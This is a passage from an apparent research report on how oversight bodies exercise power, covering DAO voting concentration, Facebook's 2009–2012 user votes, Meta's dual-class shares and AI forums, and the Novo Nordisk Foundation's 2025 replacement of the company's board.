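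It also matters whom the delegates represent. Feichtinger and colleagues separated delegates who got most of their votes from one holder, often themselves, from those with broader support. The broadly supported delegates had about 56% of the votes at ENS and 44% at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, but almost none in most of the other DAOs. ENS and Gitcoin had given tokens to users on condition that they chose a delegate. About 60% of ENS holders had a say in the average vote, directly or through a delegate. Both DAOs had lower turnout among delegates, since many of those chosen never voted. Requiring members to choose a delegate at the start can apparently get many more of them represented, even if power ends up with a few delegates.

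### The developers' share

The people who build and run a DAO's software are its nearest equivalent to managers. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the vote these people controlled. The study linked the addresses of owners, administrators and developers, which it grouped as "contributors", to about 35,000 proposals in 872 DAOs on Snapshot between November 2020 and December 2022.

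In most DAOs the contributors had little weight, with a median of about 4% of the votes cast. They had a majority on average in 66 DAOs (7.5%), although this figure also counts people who contributed to other DAOs. Contributors voting in their own DAO had decided at least one proposal by themselves in 178 DAOs (20.4%), and they had decided about 6% of all proposals.

So outright control by insiders was the exception, as far as the addresses show. The true figures may be higher, because an insider who votes from an address that nobody has linked to the project would count as an ordinary member. The study also measures only votes. Contributors usually know the software better than anyone else, and in Aghion and Tirole's model such an advantage lets an agent decide without any votes.

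Kitzler and colleagues also looked at token holdings in the days before 8,116 votes. In 1,202 cases (14.8%) the majority of the tokens had changed hands, and such shifts became much more frequent just before voting began. Some buyers probably wanted to influence the result. Feichtinger and colleagues describe one case in which the team of a failed investment project bought tokens in another DAO to vote for refunds to victims of a hack.

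### What large holders do with their power

Concentrated voting power matters more when large holders' interests differ from everyone else's. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2026) models such a conflict between many small users and one large holder, a "whale", who could gain privately from a proposal that harms the platform. To pass it against the users' wishes, the whale must own half of the tokens. Buying them drives up the price, and the whale's tokens lose value if the platform does.

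In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the proposal would give the whale a private gain of 60 and reduce the platform's value by 100. Buying a fraction x of all the tokens costs an extra 1,000x² because the price rises.

- A whale with 10% of the tokens has to buy another 40%, which costs 160, and then bears half of the loss, or 50. The total cost is 210, so the proposal is not worth it.
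- A whale with 45% has to buy only 5%, which costs 2.5. The total is 52.5, and the proposal pays.
- A whale with 80% buys nothing but bears a loss of 80, so it does not pay.

The most dangerous whale is therefore one with a mid-sized stake, who is close enough to a majority to buy it cheaply but owns too little to bear the full damage. The model also implies that hard-to-buy tokens and rules that make voters lock up their tokens both protect small users.

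Han and colleagues studied 570 DAOs from July 2020 to September 2024. They compared how concentrated the votes were each week with how fast the platform grew the following week, measured by the value of the assets deposited in it. When concentration was one standard deviation higher, growth was 3.9 percentage points lower. DAOs with staking grew 5.6 to 7.2 points faster per week than others. These differences are large, since the average platform in the sample was shrinking slightly.

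Other studies have found weaker effects of concentrated ownership. Laturnus (2023), in *The Economics of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 2,377 DAOs and concluded that concentrated ownership mattered little for their value, while DAOs with higher turnout did better. Madhwal and colleagues found that measures of concentration explained little about token returns after controlling for the price of Bitcoin. The studies measure different outcomes, so their findings may not conflict. Weekly deposits can fall before a token's price reflects any problem, and neither deposits nor prices show who supported or opposed a decision.

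Evidence on individual votes is more direct. Ziegler and colleagues cite a study of Decentraland, a virtual world, in which the largest voter was on the winning side nearly 95% of the time and a single voter approved about 45% of the grants. The first figure could mean that the largest voter usually agreed with the majority, but such agreement cannot easily explain the second. Rossello's *Blockholders and strategic voting in DAOs' governance* also found that large voters influence results, and that investors notice whether large voters use this power in line with small holders' interests.

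### Getting a result carried out

Winning a DAO vote doesn't guarantee that the result takes effect. The gap between the vote and the outcome is small where a smart contract makes the change automatically. Kitzler and colleagues point out that it can be wide on Snapshot, where only the result reaches the blockchain and the DAO may not act on it. When Born and colleagues studied MakerDAO, it held non-binding polls before binding votes. Some changes at Ampleforth went through a shared wallet that required several people's signatures, so they depended on those people's cooperation.

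Two DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect a seven-member council every six months. The election takes place off the blockchain, and the outgoing members have to remove themselves from the shared wallet and add their successors. The software would not prevent them from refusing, which would leave the newly elected council without access to the money. Pahari and colleagues do not mention a refusal.

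Arbitrum, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, had a real dispute of this kind in spring 2023. Shortly after the network gave out its voting tokens, the foundation behind it asked holders to approve a package that included about $1 billion in tokens for the foundation itself. While the vote was still open, the foundation disclosed that it had already sold or lent some of the tokens and described the vote as ratifying decisions it had already made. A large majority voted against the package. Kitzler and colleagues mention the foundation's plan among the signs that DAOs do not always live up to their aims.

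The holders did win some concessions. The foundation split the package into smaller proposals and accepted limits on how fast it could spend the tokens, and these proposals passed. Holders later rejected a motion to make the foundation return most of the tokens. So the vote changed the terms, but the foundation had controlled the tokens from the start and had not waited for permission to use them. Similarly, OpenAI's board won concessions in 2023 but could not uphold its main decision.

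Many DAOs also deliberately give a few people emergency powers. Born and colleagues write that founding developers or investors sometimes keep a veto, and that people close to Aave can exercise significant influence in a crisis. There is a good argument for such powers, because a week-long vote is too slow to stop a theft that takes minutes, and thieves took about $1.1 billion from protocols like Aave in 2023. But the people who hold these powers usually also decide what counts as an emergency.

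A DAO vote can sometimes be fast enough for an emergency. In March 2023, the digital dollar USDC fell to 87 cents after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which held some of its reserves. MakerDAO had about $3.1 billion of USDC. Its risk team proposed emergency limits, and members approved them and put them into effect within 48 hours. The system deserves credit for that speed, though the members were mostly approving what the specialists had drafted.

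### Objections to reading the records this way

One person can have many addresses, which makes measured concentration too low. If the largest member in the example split his 40 votes equally among four addresses, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.30 to 0.16 and the Nakamoto coefficient would rise from 2 to 4, though his power would be unchanged. People with separate holdings may also vote together, so *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring decentralisation by blocs of voters with closely aligned interests. On this view, the low counts reported by Feichtinger and colleagues are upper limits on the number of independent people needed to control those DAOs.

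Exchanges cause the opposite error, since one address may hold the tokens of thousands of customers. Feichtinger and colleagues left out exchange accounts for this reason. Born and colleagues included them but could not tell an exchange's own tokens from its customers'. Leaving them out may also be wrong, because an exchange can vote with its customers' tokens. In 2022 Binance registered to vote at Uniswap with a very large holding, then withdrew after an outcry and said the registration had been a mistake. Pahari and colleagues report that Binance is also the largest holder of voting tokens at Lido, where voting requires no registration, and they believe it could determine results there. So far, exchanges have not made a regular practice of voting with customers' tokens.

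Low turnout may also mean that members are content. Most proposals are technical. In Born and colleagues' sample, 28% concerned risk settings and 23% concerned which assets to accept, while about 1% concerned the rules of governance. A holder could reasonably leave such things to people who understand them, and could sell the tokens if they did badly. This explanation surely accounts for part of the silence, but there is evidence against it as a full explanation:

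- The interviews in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) suggest that token voting discourages small holders, who see that the core team often has a majority anyway.
- Many tokens sit where their owners cannot vote with them, whatever the owners think.
- In Laturnus's data, DAOs with higher turnout performed better. If people stayed away because they were happy, one might expect the opposite, although success may also attract voters.
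- Indexed Finance, an investment project, nearly lost money from its treasury to a hostile proposal because few people were paying attention. One prominent member raised the alarm, and others voted it down at the last minute.

Members of Indexed Finance could oppose the proposal, as Strauss's test requires, but only because somebody noticed in time.

Finally, token holders are investors who want their tokens to gain value, and nobody chose them to protect the public, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a charity's board or a group of trustees would act. This objection is largely right. Turnout in DAOs also predicts no more about a small board than turnout in unions does, and a director with one vote cannot form a quorum alone.

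### What applies to companies

The findings apply most directly to shareholders. A company's votes, like a DAO's, can be spread widely on paper, but Born and colleagues note that a small group of regular voters largely decides the results in both. Listed companies have safeguards that DAOs mostly lack, such as disclosure rules and legal duties for directors. Their shareholders also decide most matters once a year and receive the documents beforehand, whereas DAO proposals arrive all year round. But a holder of 40% of a company's votes may not need an ally either if many other shareholders don't vote. A founder's stake is therefore better measured as a share of the votes normally cast than as a share of all votes.

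Han and colleagues' model also suggests a lesson about shares with extra votes. In a DAO, the whale must own half of the tokens to win, so it bears half of the damage. With ten-vote shares, a founder could hold 51% of the votes but only 10% of the economic value. The founder would then bear only 10 of the 100 in the example above and would need no extra shares, so any private gain above 10 would be worth it. Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is less extreme, since he owns nearly half of the company and would bear nearly half of the cost of a bad decision. But if the harm fell on people who own no shares, as it might with a dangerous AI system, owning more of the company would not restrain him.

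Curve's holders still own their tokens, but Convex has most of the votes. A company's outside investors can likewise give up their votes in exchange for returns, as buyers of non-voting shares do, and each has good reason to accept the terms. Control can then pass to someone the investors never chose, without anyone seizing it. An oversight body can lose its independence in the same way, by accepting small restrictions one at a time in return for funding.

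The gap between a vote and its execution matters for every kind of oversight body, including those without investors. Arbitrum's foundation could act first because it already had the tokens. Similarly, managers of an AI company control the models, computers and staff, so a board that votes against a launch depends on them to stop it. DAOs partly solve this problem with a compulsory delay, which gives everyone notice before a decision takes effect. A company could do the same by requiring its managers to tell the oversight body about a launch some weeks ahead, and by giving someone else the technical means to stop it. The delay would have to be built into the system, as it is at Uniswap, because managers in a hurry can ignore one that exists only in a policy.

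## Facebook's user votes, 2009 to 2012

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook (now Meta, which develops AI models) held three user votes on the documents that governed its site. It promised to follow the result if more than 30% of active users took part. Users had only that promise to rely on, whereas Uniswap's software carries out the proposals its members pass. Turnout never reached 0.5%. Users rejected the company's proposals twice, and the company adopted them both times, including the final proposal to end user voting.

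### How the rule arose

In February 2009 Facebook revised its terms of service and appeared to claim a perpetual licence to everything users uploaded, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS*. About 150,000 users formed a protest group on the site. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, planned to complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. Facebook restored the old terms and offered users a vote on new ones, according to EPIC's *Facebook Seeks Vote on Site Governance* (2009).

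Under the procedure that Facebook (2009) set out on 26 February, users would comment and then vote on a set of principles and on a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, the new contract between the company and its users. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users voted. New products had to comply with the documents, but Facebook would make decisions about products without a user vote.

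Facebook would put later changes to the documents to a vote only if they drew 7,000 user comments. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos examined the whole system in *A Democracy called Facebook*. Only two of the eleven later proposals subject to this rule received enough comments, and Facebook put the other nine into effect without a vote.

### The three votes

The first vote ran from 16 to 23 April 2009 and offered a choice between the new documents and the old terms. About 74% of voters chose the new documents. More than 600,000 people voted, which Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, called "a small number" (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). The company adopted the documents even though turnout fell short of the threshold. In a post quoted in Consumerist's *Facebook Voting Has Ended; New Terms Being Considered Despite Small Turnout* (2009),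 Ullyot wrote that the company would consider lowering the threshold, but it never lowered it.

The next vote came three years later. In spring 2012 Facebook proposed changes to its privacy policy and its Statement of Rights and Responsibilities. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who led a group called Europe versus Facebook, set up a website to help users send in comments. About 40,000 arrived in a week, according to Computerwoche's *Facebook Claims on Policy Change Vote Turnout Stir Image Problem*, and Facebook had to hold a vote, which ended on 8 June. Of the 342,632 people who took part, 297,883 voted to keep the existing documents, according to the company's statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, but Facebook adopted the new ones.

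On 21 November 2012, the day before Thanksgiving, Facebook proposed to end the voting and gave users seven days to comment. Elliot Schrage, the company's vice president for communications, explained in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that the 7,000-comment trigger for a vote had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Users again sent more than 7,000 comments, so the proposal went to a vote, which closed on 10 December. Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) reported that 589,141 of 668,872 voters had wanted to keep the existing documents. The new documents took effect the day after the vote closed.

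| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | about 200 million | over 900 million | about 1.06 billion |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | about 60 million | over 270 million | about 318 million |
| Votes cast | over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | about 0.3% | about 0.04% | about 0.06% |
| Result | about 74% for the proposal | 86.9% against | 88.1% against |
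| Facebook's decision | Adopted it | Adopted it | Adopted it |

Engelmann and colleagues put the 2009 threshold a little higher, at over 66 million votes, but the vote fell far short of either figure. Turnout was also far below the roughly 5% typical of DAOs. To keep their right to vote in December 2012, users would have needed about 475 times as many voters as took part.

The 2009 vote shows little about power by Dahl's test, because the company and the voters wanted the same thing. They disagreed in both 2012 votes, and the company prevailed. Users had achieved more before they could vote. In February 2009, a protest group of 150,000 and the prospect of a complaint to a regulator made Facebook withdraw its terms, while nearly 590,000 votes in December 2012 did not stop the company's proposed changes.

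### How the threshold worked

A minimum turnout normally protects the existing rules. At Uniswap, a proposal that misses the quorum fails, so members who do not vote help keep the rules as they are. Facebook's threshold instead favored the company's proposals, because if too few people voted, the result was only advisory and the company could adopt its own proposal. Users who had never heard of the vote, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, therefore helped to pass changes, as did users who opposed a change but did not vote.

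The threshold also rose as Facebook grew, which made it harder for any group to win a vote. Forcing a vote became easier for a small group, because the number of comments needed stayed at 7,000. That was one user in about 29,000 in 2009 and one in about 150,000 by December 2012.

Facebook also wrote the questions, and in each vote users could only accept or reject the documents as a whole. The December 2012 package contained new message filters, changes to how Facebook shared data with its affiliates, and the end of voting, so users could not accept the filters and keep the vote.

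Facebook was also responsible for telling users about the vote. Schrems said it "hid the polling center" in June 2012, while Facebook replied that it had shown users nearly a billion notices, according to Computerwoche's *User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism*. In December it emailed more than a billion users, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from the weeks around that vote and found many complaints about the notice. Some users had found the email in their spam folders after voting closed.

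Better notice would have raised turnout, but not enough to meet the threshold. A hundred times as many votes in December 2012 would have been about 67 million, roughly a fifth of the number required. The actual turnout would have missed even a 1% threshold, which would have required more than 10 million votes. Keeping the old documents whenever turnout fell short would have been a more effective reform.

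It is unclear whether Facebook meant the threshold to be unreachable. Nobody had held such a vote before, and Ullyot said the company had hoped for a bigger turnout. But after April 2009 the company knew that a widely advertised vote had drawn about 0.3% of its users, and it kept the 30% rule for three more years. A 30% quorum might be reasonable for a few thousand people who work together, such as the Anthropic employees who have their own vote, but on a website with a billion users it left the decision with the company.

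### The case against mass votes

Facebook had a serious argument for ending the votes. Very few people will read a long legal document and vote on it, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Without a threshold, 0.06% of users could have blocked a change for everyone else. In June 2012 a campaign group had recruited many of the commenters and probably many of the voters.

The comments support part of this argument. *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues* (Ortutay, 2012) reports that users often left objections of one or two words. Engelmann and colleagues found many copied messages, some of which declared that Facebook could not use the writer's data without written consent. These declarations had no legal effect. Many users wrongly believed that Facebook owned their intellectual property.

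Facebook could also point to other checks. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Schrage noted that the company was now subject to US securities regulation and to regular privacy audits under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and that the Irish data protection regulator had audited it. He also said that comments had led to dozens of substantive changes since 2009. Engelmann and colleagues thought the comments had little or no influence on decisions, but they did not compare successive drafts, so it is hard to tell who is right.

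These are good reasons not to let a tiny, self-selected group decide, but they do not justify treating everyone else's silence as permission. If 669,000 voters were too few and too unrepresentative to reject a change for a billion people, the 80,000 who supported it could hardly accept it for them. Regulators can impose penalties, which makes them a stronger safeguard in some ways, but they enforce the law and have no duty to find out what users prefer. Facebook could have addressed both the low turnout and the unrepresentative voters by keeping the vote binding and putting it to a random sample of users.

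### Shareholders who cannot outvote the founder

Facebook cannot abolish its shareholders' vote as easily as it abolished its users' vote, but the shareholders' vote gives them little more control over Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and 60.8% of all votes, although his shares are only about 13.5% of the total.

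Shareholders regularly propose to end this arrangement. The 2026 proposal, from NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, asked the board to move to one vote per share, for example over seven years. It received 26.5% of the votes cast at the annual meeting on 27 May. In the newsletter post *Meta AGM Results*, corpgov subtracted all of Zuckerberg's votes from those against and estimated that 85.2% of the other shareholders' votes supported the proposal. NorthStar claimed 88% for 2025, and an earlier version of the proposal, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, claimed 84% for 2024.

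These are estimates because Meta does not publish results by class of share. The 2026 figure assumes that Zuckerberg voted every share against the proposal, which is likely but unconfirmed. Another proposal that year, for Meta to publish the results by class, also failed. It got 20.1% of the votes, or an estimated 64.7% without Zuckerberg's.

The proposal for equal votes needed a majority of the votes cast. If every other shareholder had voted for it and Zuckerberg against, it would have received 39.2%. Even a majority would not have bound the board, because the proposal was only a request. The board opposed it, arguing that the share structure lets managers focus on the long term and that all the directors except Zuckerberg are independent. But he casts most of the votes when those directors are elected.

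Long-term control by a founder can be valuable when investors want quick profits, and Meta, like SpaceX, discloses who is in control. In 2026, a proposal for a report on the data Meta uses for AI got an estimated 32.9% of the votes from shareholders other than Zuckerberg, and one for an assessment of how its AI chatbots affect data protection got 21.3%. One vote per share would make Zuckerberg answerable to these other investors, but it would not have produced stricter oversight of AI that year, because most of them did not support the proposals.

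### Meta's consultations on AI

Meta has since begun to consult the public in a way that avoids the main weakness of the Facebook votes. Its Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, use samples chosen to represent each country's population. Participants read briefing materials, discuss the issues in groups of eight to ten, question experts, and answer a survey before and after. Meta lists forums on generative AI in October 2023, with 1,545 people from four countries, and October 2024, with 887 people from five. In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for users.

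Answers to some questions in the 2023 forum moved by as much as 20.5%, according to *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024). After the discussions, most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are dealing with a chatbot. A few hundred people who have spent time on a question are probably a better guide to what users would want than the 669,000 people who chose to vote.

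Meta has not promised to follow the forums' results, however. Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), published when the company launched the first AI forum, described the purpose as generating feedback. Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, wrote that the findings "can help plan for future work". No threshold makes a result binding, so in this respect the forums give users less formal power than the votes did.

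The forums may still have influenced some products. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the first AI forum with guiding the company's notices about AI features, its approach to chatbot memory, and a more neutral default style for AI agents. How much the forum affected these decisions is unclear. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want this. The neutral default is better evidence of influence, though Meta has not shown that it would have chosen differently without the forum.

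A clearer test would be a finding that costs Meta money to follow. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were cautious about agents handling complex medical or financial tasks, but more open to them if users had safeguards such as final approval. If Meta released an agent that made large payments without asking the user, it would be ignoring this advice but not breaking any promise to the participants. The Stanford lab publishes the results, so outsiders could at least notice.

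### The six questions for the user votes

1. Who selected the body? Nobody chose the voters, since every active user could take part. In practice they selected themselves, and campaigners recruited many of them.

2. What did it know? Users could read the proposed documents and the company's explanation of them. They had no independent adviser, and the comments suggest that many misunderstood the terms they were voting on.

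3. What could it do alone? Seven thousand users could force a vote. Thirty percent could have blocked a change, but users could not amend a proposal, put forward their own or vote on a product.

4. What did using its power cost? Each voter lost a few minutes. The prohibitive cost was that of persuading hundreds of millions of people to do the same within a week.

5. Who could take the power away? Facebook, by the same procedure it used for any other change to its terms. Users could have stopped it only by reaching the threshold that no vote had come close to.

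6. Who outside would enforce it? The rule was part of Facebook's terms, so if turnout had passed 30% and the company had ignored the result, a user might have sued for breach of contract, or a regulator might have treated the broken promise as deceptive. Nobody had occasion to try, because Facebook followed its own rule each time.

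## Novo Nordisk: a foundation that replaced its company's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish nonprofit, has the same kind of control over Novo Nordisk that Mark Zuckerberg has over Meta, where outside shareholders cannot outvote him. Novo Nordisk is a large drug company that makes Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. In October 2025 the foundation and the company's directors disagreed about who should sit on the board. Twenty-four days after the dispute became public, seven directors had left and the foundation's chairman also chaired the company.

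### A nonprofit with most of the votes

The foundation is an enterprise foundation, the Danish term for a nonprofit that owns businesses and spends the income on charitable purposes. It has no owners. It holds its shares through Novo Holdings, an investment company it wholly owns.

Novo Nordisk's B shares trade in Copenhagen and New York. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as B shares of the same face value. Novo Nordisk reported that Novo Holdings had 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes in November 2024, and Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* gives almost identical figures for the following year. The totals in Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights* (2025) imply that the A shares alone carried about 76% of the votes that shareholders could cast when the dispute became public.

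Shareholders elect their directors every year by simple majority, so the foundation can fill all of those seats even if every other shareholder objects. Danish law also lets employees elect half as many directors as the shareholders do. Changing the company's articles takes two thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. With 28% of the capital, the foundation can block such a change but usually cannot make one alone.

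The foundation cannot simply sell its control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* require its directors to prevent any sale of the A shares and to set money aside so that the foundation can keep its majority by buying new shares when the company issues them. The directors may give up control only as part of a capital increase or a deal such as a merger, and only if they think the business needs this to stay internationally competitive. Even then, they need a two-thirds majority and the consent of the Danish foundation authority, a public supervisor. By contrast, xAI dropped its benefit status without telling the public.

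The foundation exists partly to support the company it controls. Its first purpose is to provide a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk, its sister company Novonesis (which makes enzymes and microbes), and other companies in which Novo Holdings has a large stake. Its other purposes are to support medical research, research hospitals for diabetes in Denmark, and further scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

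The foundation normally leaves the running of its companies to others. According to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*, Novo Holdings nominates two directors to each company's board, and independent boards and their managers run the companies.

### How the foundation got its way

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021, and the drug made it Europe's most valuable company. It then lost much of its lead because of supply shortages and competition from the American company Eli Lilly, and its share price began to fall in mid-2024. In 2025 the board and the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, agreed that he would step down. The foundation supported the decision and also wanted to be closer to the board's discussions, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*.

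Sørensen was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and had chaired the foundation since 2018. He joined the company's board as an observer, and Fortune (2025) reported that he expected to become a full director the next year. Over the summer he pushed the board to name a new chief executive faster, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Mike Doustdar took over on 7 August.

On 21 October the board called an extraordinary shareholders' meeting. Its chair, Helge Lund, said in Novo Nordisk's announcement (2025) that the directors had offered to add a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change. They had called the meeting after considering the foundation's position and its majority of the votes. Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand again. Only Kasim Kutay, head of Novo Holdings, and the four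 employee-elected directors would stay.

This is a rare publicly documented case of what Friedrich called anticipated reactions. The foundation never had to vote the directors out, because they knew it could. They could have stayed until their one-year terms ended at the annual meeting in March 2026, but the foundation could have replaced them then. Sørensen argued in a statement from the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) that the company was in a fast-moving market and should not wait that long.

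The quarrel was also about how much say the foundation should have. Lund told the meeting on 14 November that the two sides had failed to agree on "governance principles" as well as on the board's membership. The foundation had earlier agreed with both companies on written principles for its "engaged ownership", according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, but these evidently did not settle how far that engagement could go.

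At the meeting, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and two other directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). A fifth candidate, Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn, and the foundation chose not to replace him before the vote.

### What the other shareholders thought

Some large investors objected. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79% of the company, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). The pension fund for California's teachers planned to vote against the new directors, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). The main complaint was that one man would lead both the company and its controlling owner, which had never happened at Novo Nordisk.

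The new board nevertheless won more than 90% approval, according to Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy* (2025). That figure is a poor guide to what the other shareholders wanted, because the foundation cast most of the votes. The foundation had 77% of all votes. If shareholders with another 15% took part, the total would be about 92%, and 90% approval would need about 83%. The foundation would then have needed only 6 of the other 15 percentage points, so most of the other shareholders who voted could have been opposed. If every shareholder had voted, 90% approval would have needed a little over half of the others.

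Sørensen promised to attend to the interests of all shareholders and to talk with minority shareholders. He said he would stay for two or three years and look for a successor, after which the foundation would return to arm's length. According to BioSpace, he also told investors that the foundation did not want this kind of governance in the long term.

### The year after

The board soon regained some of its independence. At the end of 2025, two of its five shareholder-elected directors were independent by Danish standards. This was fewer than half, and Novo Nordisk's *Corporate Governance Report 2025* disclosed it as a departure from the country's recommendations. At the annual meeting on 26 March 2026, shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors (Novo Nordisk, 2026). Five of the eight were then independent.

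Changes among the managers lasted longer. The finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, will leave at the end of 2026 after 27 years with the company. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026) reported in November, in *Otte udskiftninger på to år*, that he is the eighth member of top management to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025. Novo Nordisk had about 78,500 employees when the foundation's candidates took their seats and about 68,800 four months later, after Doustdar's layoffs.

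The foundation has therefore kept what it won for more than a year. It is too early to judge whether the company is better off. Even a recovery would be weak evidence that the new board had helped, because Doustdar and his plans came before the new board.

### Why the power worked

The foundation had enough votes to decide the result on its own. OpenAI's directors also had an undisputed right to act in 2023, but they used it to remove a chief executive whom staff and investors wanted back. The foundation replaced part-time directors. Novo Nordisk's board ordinarily meets seven times a year, and the company could keep making and selling drugs while the board changed.

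The foundation also had replacements. Sørensen had run the company for sixteen years, and Kutay and the four employee directors already knew the board's business. Novo Holdings has 235 employees, who manage a large portfolio and do not report to Novo Nordisk's managers. By contrast, OpenAI's outside directors depended on Altman's executives for their evidence and for his first replacement.

No outside funder could make the foundation reconsider, and no rival investor had the means to stop it. Over the past ten years, about half of Novo Holdings' results have come from the Novo companies' dividends and the rest from other investments. Novo Holdings still depends heavily on Novo Nordisk. Its assets fell by 34% in 2025, to 694 billion Danish kroner (about $107 billion), mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price collapsed (Fierce Biotech, *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*, 2026). This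 loss gave the foundation a strong reason to intervene.

Novo Nordisk's employees apparently did not threaten to resign en masse either. The company was cutting thousands of jobs, so a threat to leave would have had little effect. Employees who left could not have taken its patents and factories with them, and no rival had offered to hire the whole staff, as Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's.

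Perhaps most important, the managers had no reason to fight the foundation. It publicly backed Doustdar and his plans, and it replaced the board partly to help him carry them out. The case shows that a foundation with the votes can replace directors, but it offers much less evidence about whether the foundation could impose a decision that the chief executive and most of the staff opposed. A foundation that wanted to stop a profitable product, for example, would probably meet more resistance.

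### How close should a foundation be?

Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, who have studied foundation-owned companies in Denmark, use the term "managerial distance" for how separate a foundation's board is from the company's managers. A foundation that shares leaders with the company may see it as the managers do, leaving nobody to judge them from outside. Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies whose foundations kept more distance tended to perform better.

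A correlation like this is weak evidence of cause because poor performance can lead a foundation to move closer to its company, as happened at Novo Nordisk. A researcher who measured the company in 2026 would find little distance between the two and a low share price, but the share price fell first. Comparing companies over time would help, though a foundation that expects trouble may also step in before the accounts show any.

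Thomsen and other colleagues have also found that foundation-owned companies tend to survive longer than others. This too is hard to interpret, because a company whose owner is not allowed to sell it is safe from a hostile takeover even if it is badly run, and founders may be more likely to leave a successful company to a foundation than a failing one.

Novo Nordisk was once a favourite example of what foundation ownership could achieve. In *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk*, Thomsen (2016) asked how much of the company's success came from its ownership. Over the previous decades, Novo Nordisk had outperformed Eli Lilly, the French drug maker Sanofi and the S&P 500 share index. By 2025 Eli Lilly was outperforming Novo Nordisk, whose ownership structure had not changed. Foundation ownership may help a company take a long view, but one company's success cannot establish that.

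Too much distance is also a problem, because an owner who knows little tends to approve whatever the company proposes. In 2025 the foundation began by asking for a place in the board's discussions. About five months later it rejected the board's plan for renewing its own membership, believing it knew enough to do so. A foundation could get the same information through an observer who holds no office in the company, and so still have someone outside who can judge the result.

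Sørensen's double role removed much of this separation. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, but the foundation's board must now judge a company board that the foundation's chairman leads. It is also doubtful that he counts as an outsider, since he ran the company until 2016. The boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and company also overlap.

### The case against the foundation

Independent directors are supposed to protect shareholders who cannot protect themselves. Novo Nordisk's independent directors proposed a compromise, which the foundation rejected. For the next four months, the board's research committee had no independent members, and Sørensen led the committee that looks for new directors. The old board had just completed its annual self-evaluation. The company passed the results to the new chair but drew no conclusions from them because, it said, the board had changed.

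The foundation has a good reply because the old directors had been in charge through several profit warnings, and Sørensen thought they had reacted too slowly to the company's decline in the United States, its most important market. Electing directors is the shareholders' job, and anyone who bought B shares could have known who controlled the votes.

The other objection is that a nonprofit's control need not serve the public. The foundation gave commercial reasons for replacing the board, above all the need to regain growth. These reasons fit its purposes, since its first purpose is the company's stability and the company's profits help pay for its giving. The foundation put 11.8 billion kroner into grants and philanthropic investments in 2025. Its charitable and financial interests agreed in this dispute, but they might conflict if, say, cheaper obesity drugs would help more patients but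 reduce the dividend.

An AI developer's nonprofit may face that conflict more often, because its mission could require the company to delay a product or give up income. The Danish case is good evidence that a nonprofit can have real control over a company, but it offers little evidence of whether a nonprofit would use that control at its own expense.

### The six questions for the foundation

1. Who selects the body? The foundation's directors choose their own successors by a two-thirds majority, and the employee representatives on its board take no part in choosing them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board Competency Profile* sets a normal limit of 12 years and requires at least two members with experience from the Novo companies and two who are independent of them.

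2. What does it know? It normally has two nominees on the company's board. In 2025 it added Sørensen, who knew the business from the inside, although his knowledge of daily operations was nine years old.

3. What can it do alone? It can replace every director whom shareholders elect. It cannot remove the employees' directors or dismiss the chief executive directly, but a board of its own choosing can dismiss him.

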